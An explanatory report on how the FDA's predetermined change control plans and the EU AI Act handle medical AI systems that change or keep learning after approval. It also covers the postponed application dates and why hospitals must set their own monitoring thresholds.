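In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices to get some future changes approved in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

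A plan might cover regular retraining on data from new patients, but an emergency repair that adds a new kind of input may fall outside it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some changes still require a new submission. The guidance isn't binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities."

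The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, changes to a system that keeps learning don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Article 15 requires providers to limit the risk that a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Article 72 requires them to monitor performance after release, and Article 26 requires organizations that use a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

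These duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them and made other targeted amendments to the Act. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Providers should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 wording.

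*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that US and European regulators stress continued monitoring of models but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance. A hospital therefore has to choose its own alarm level, fallback and exit rule, preferably before it needs them.
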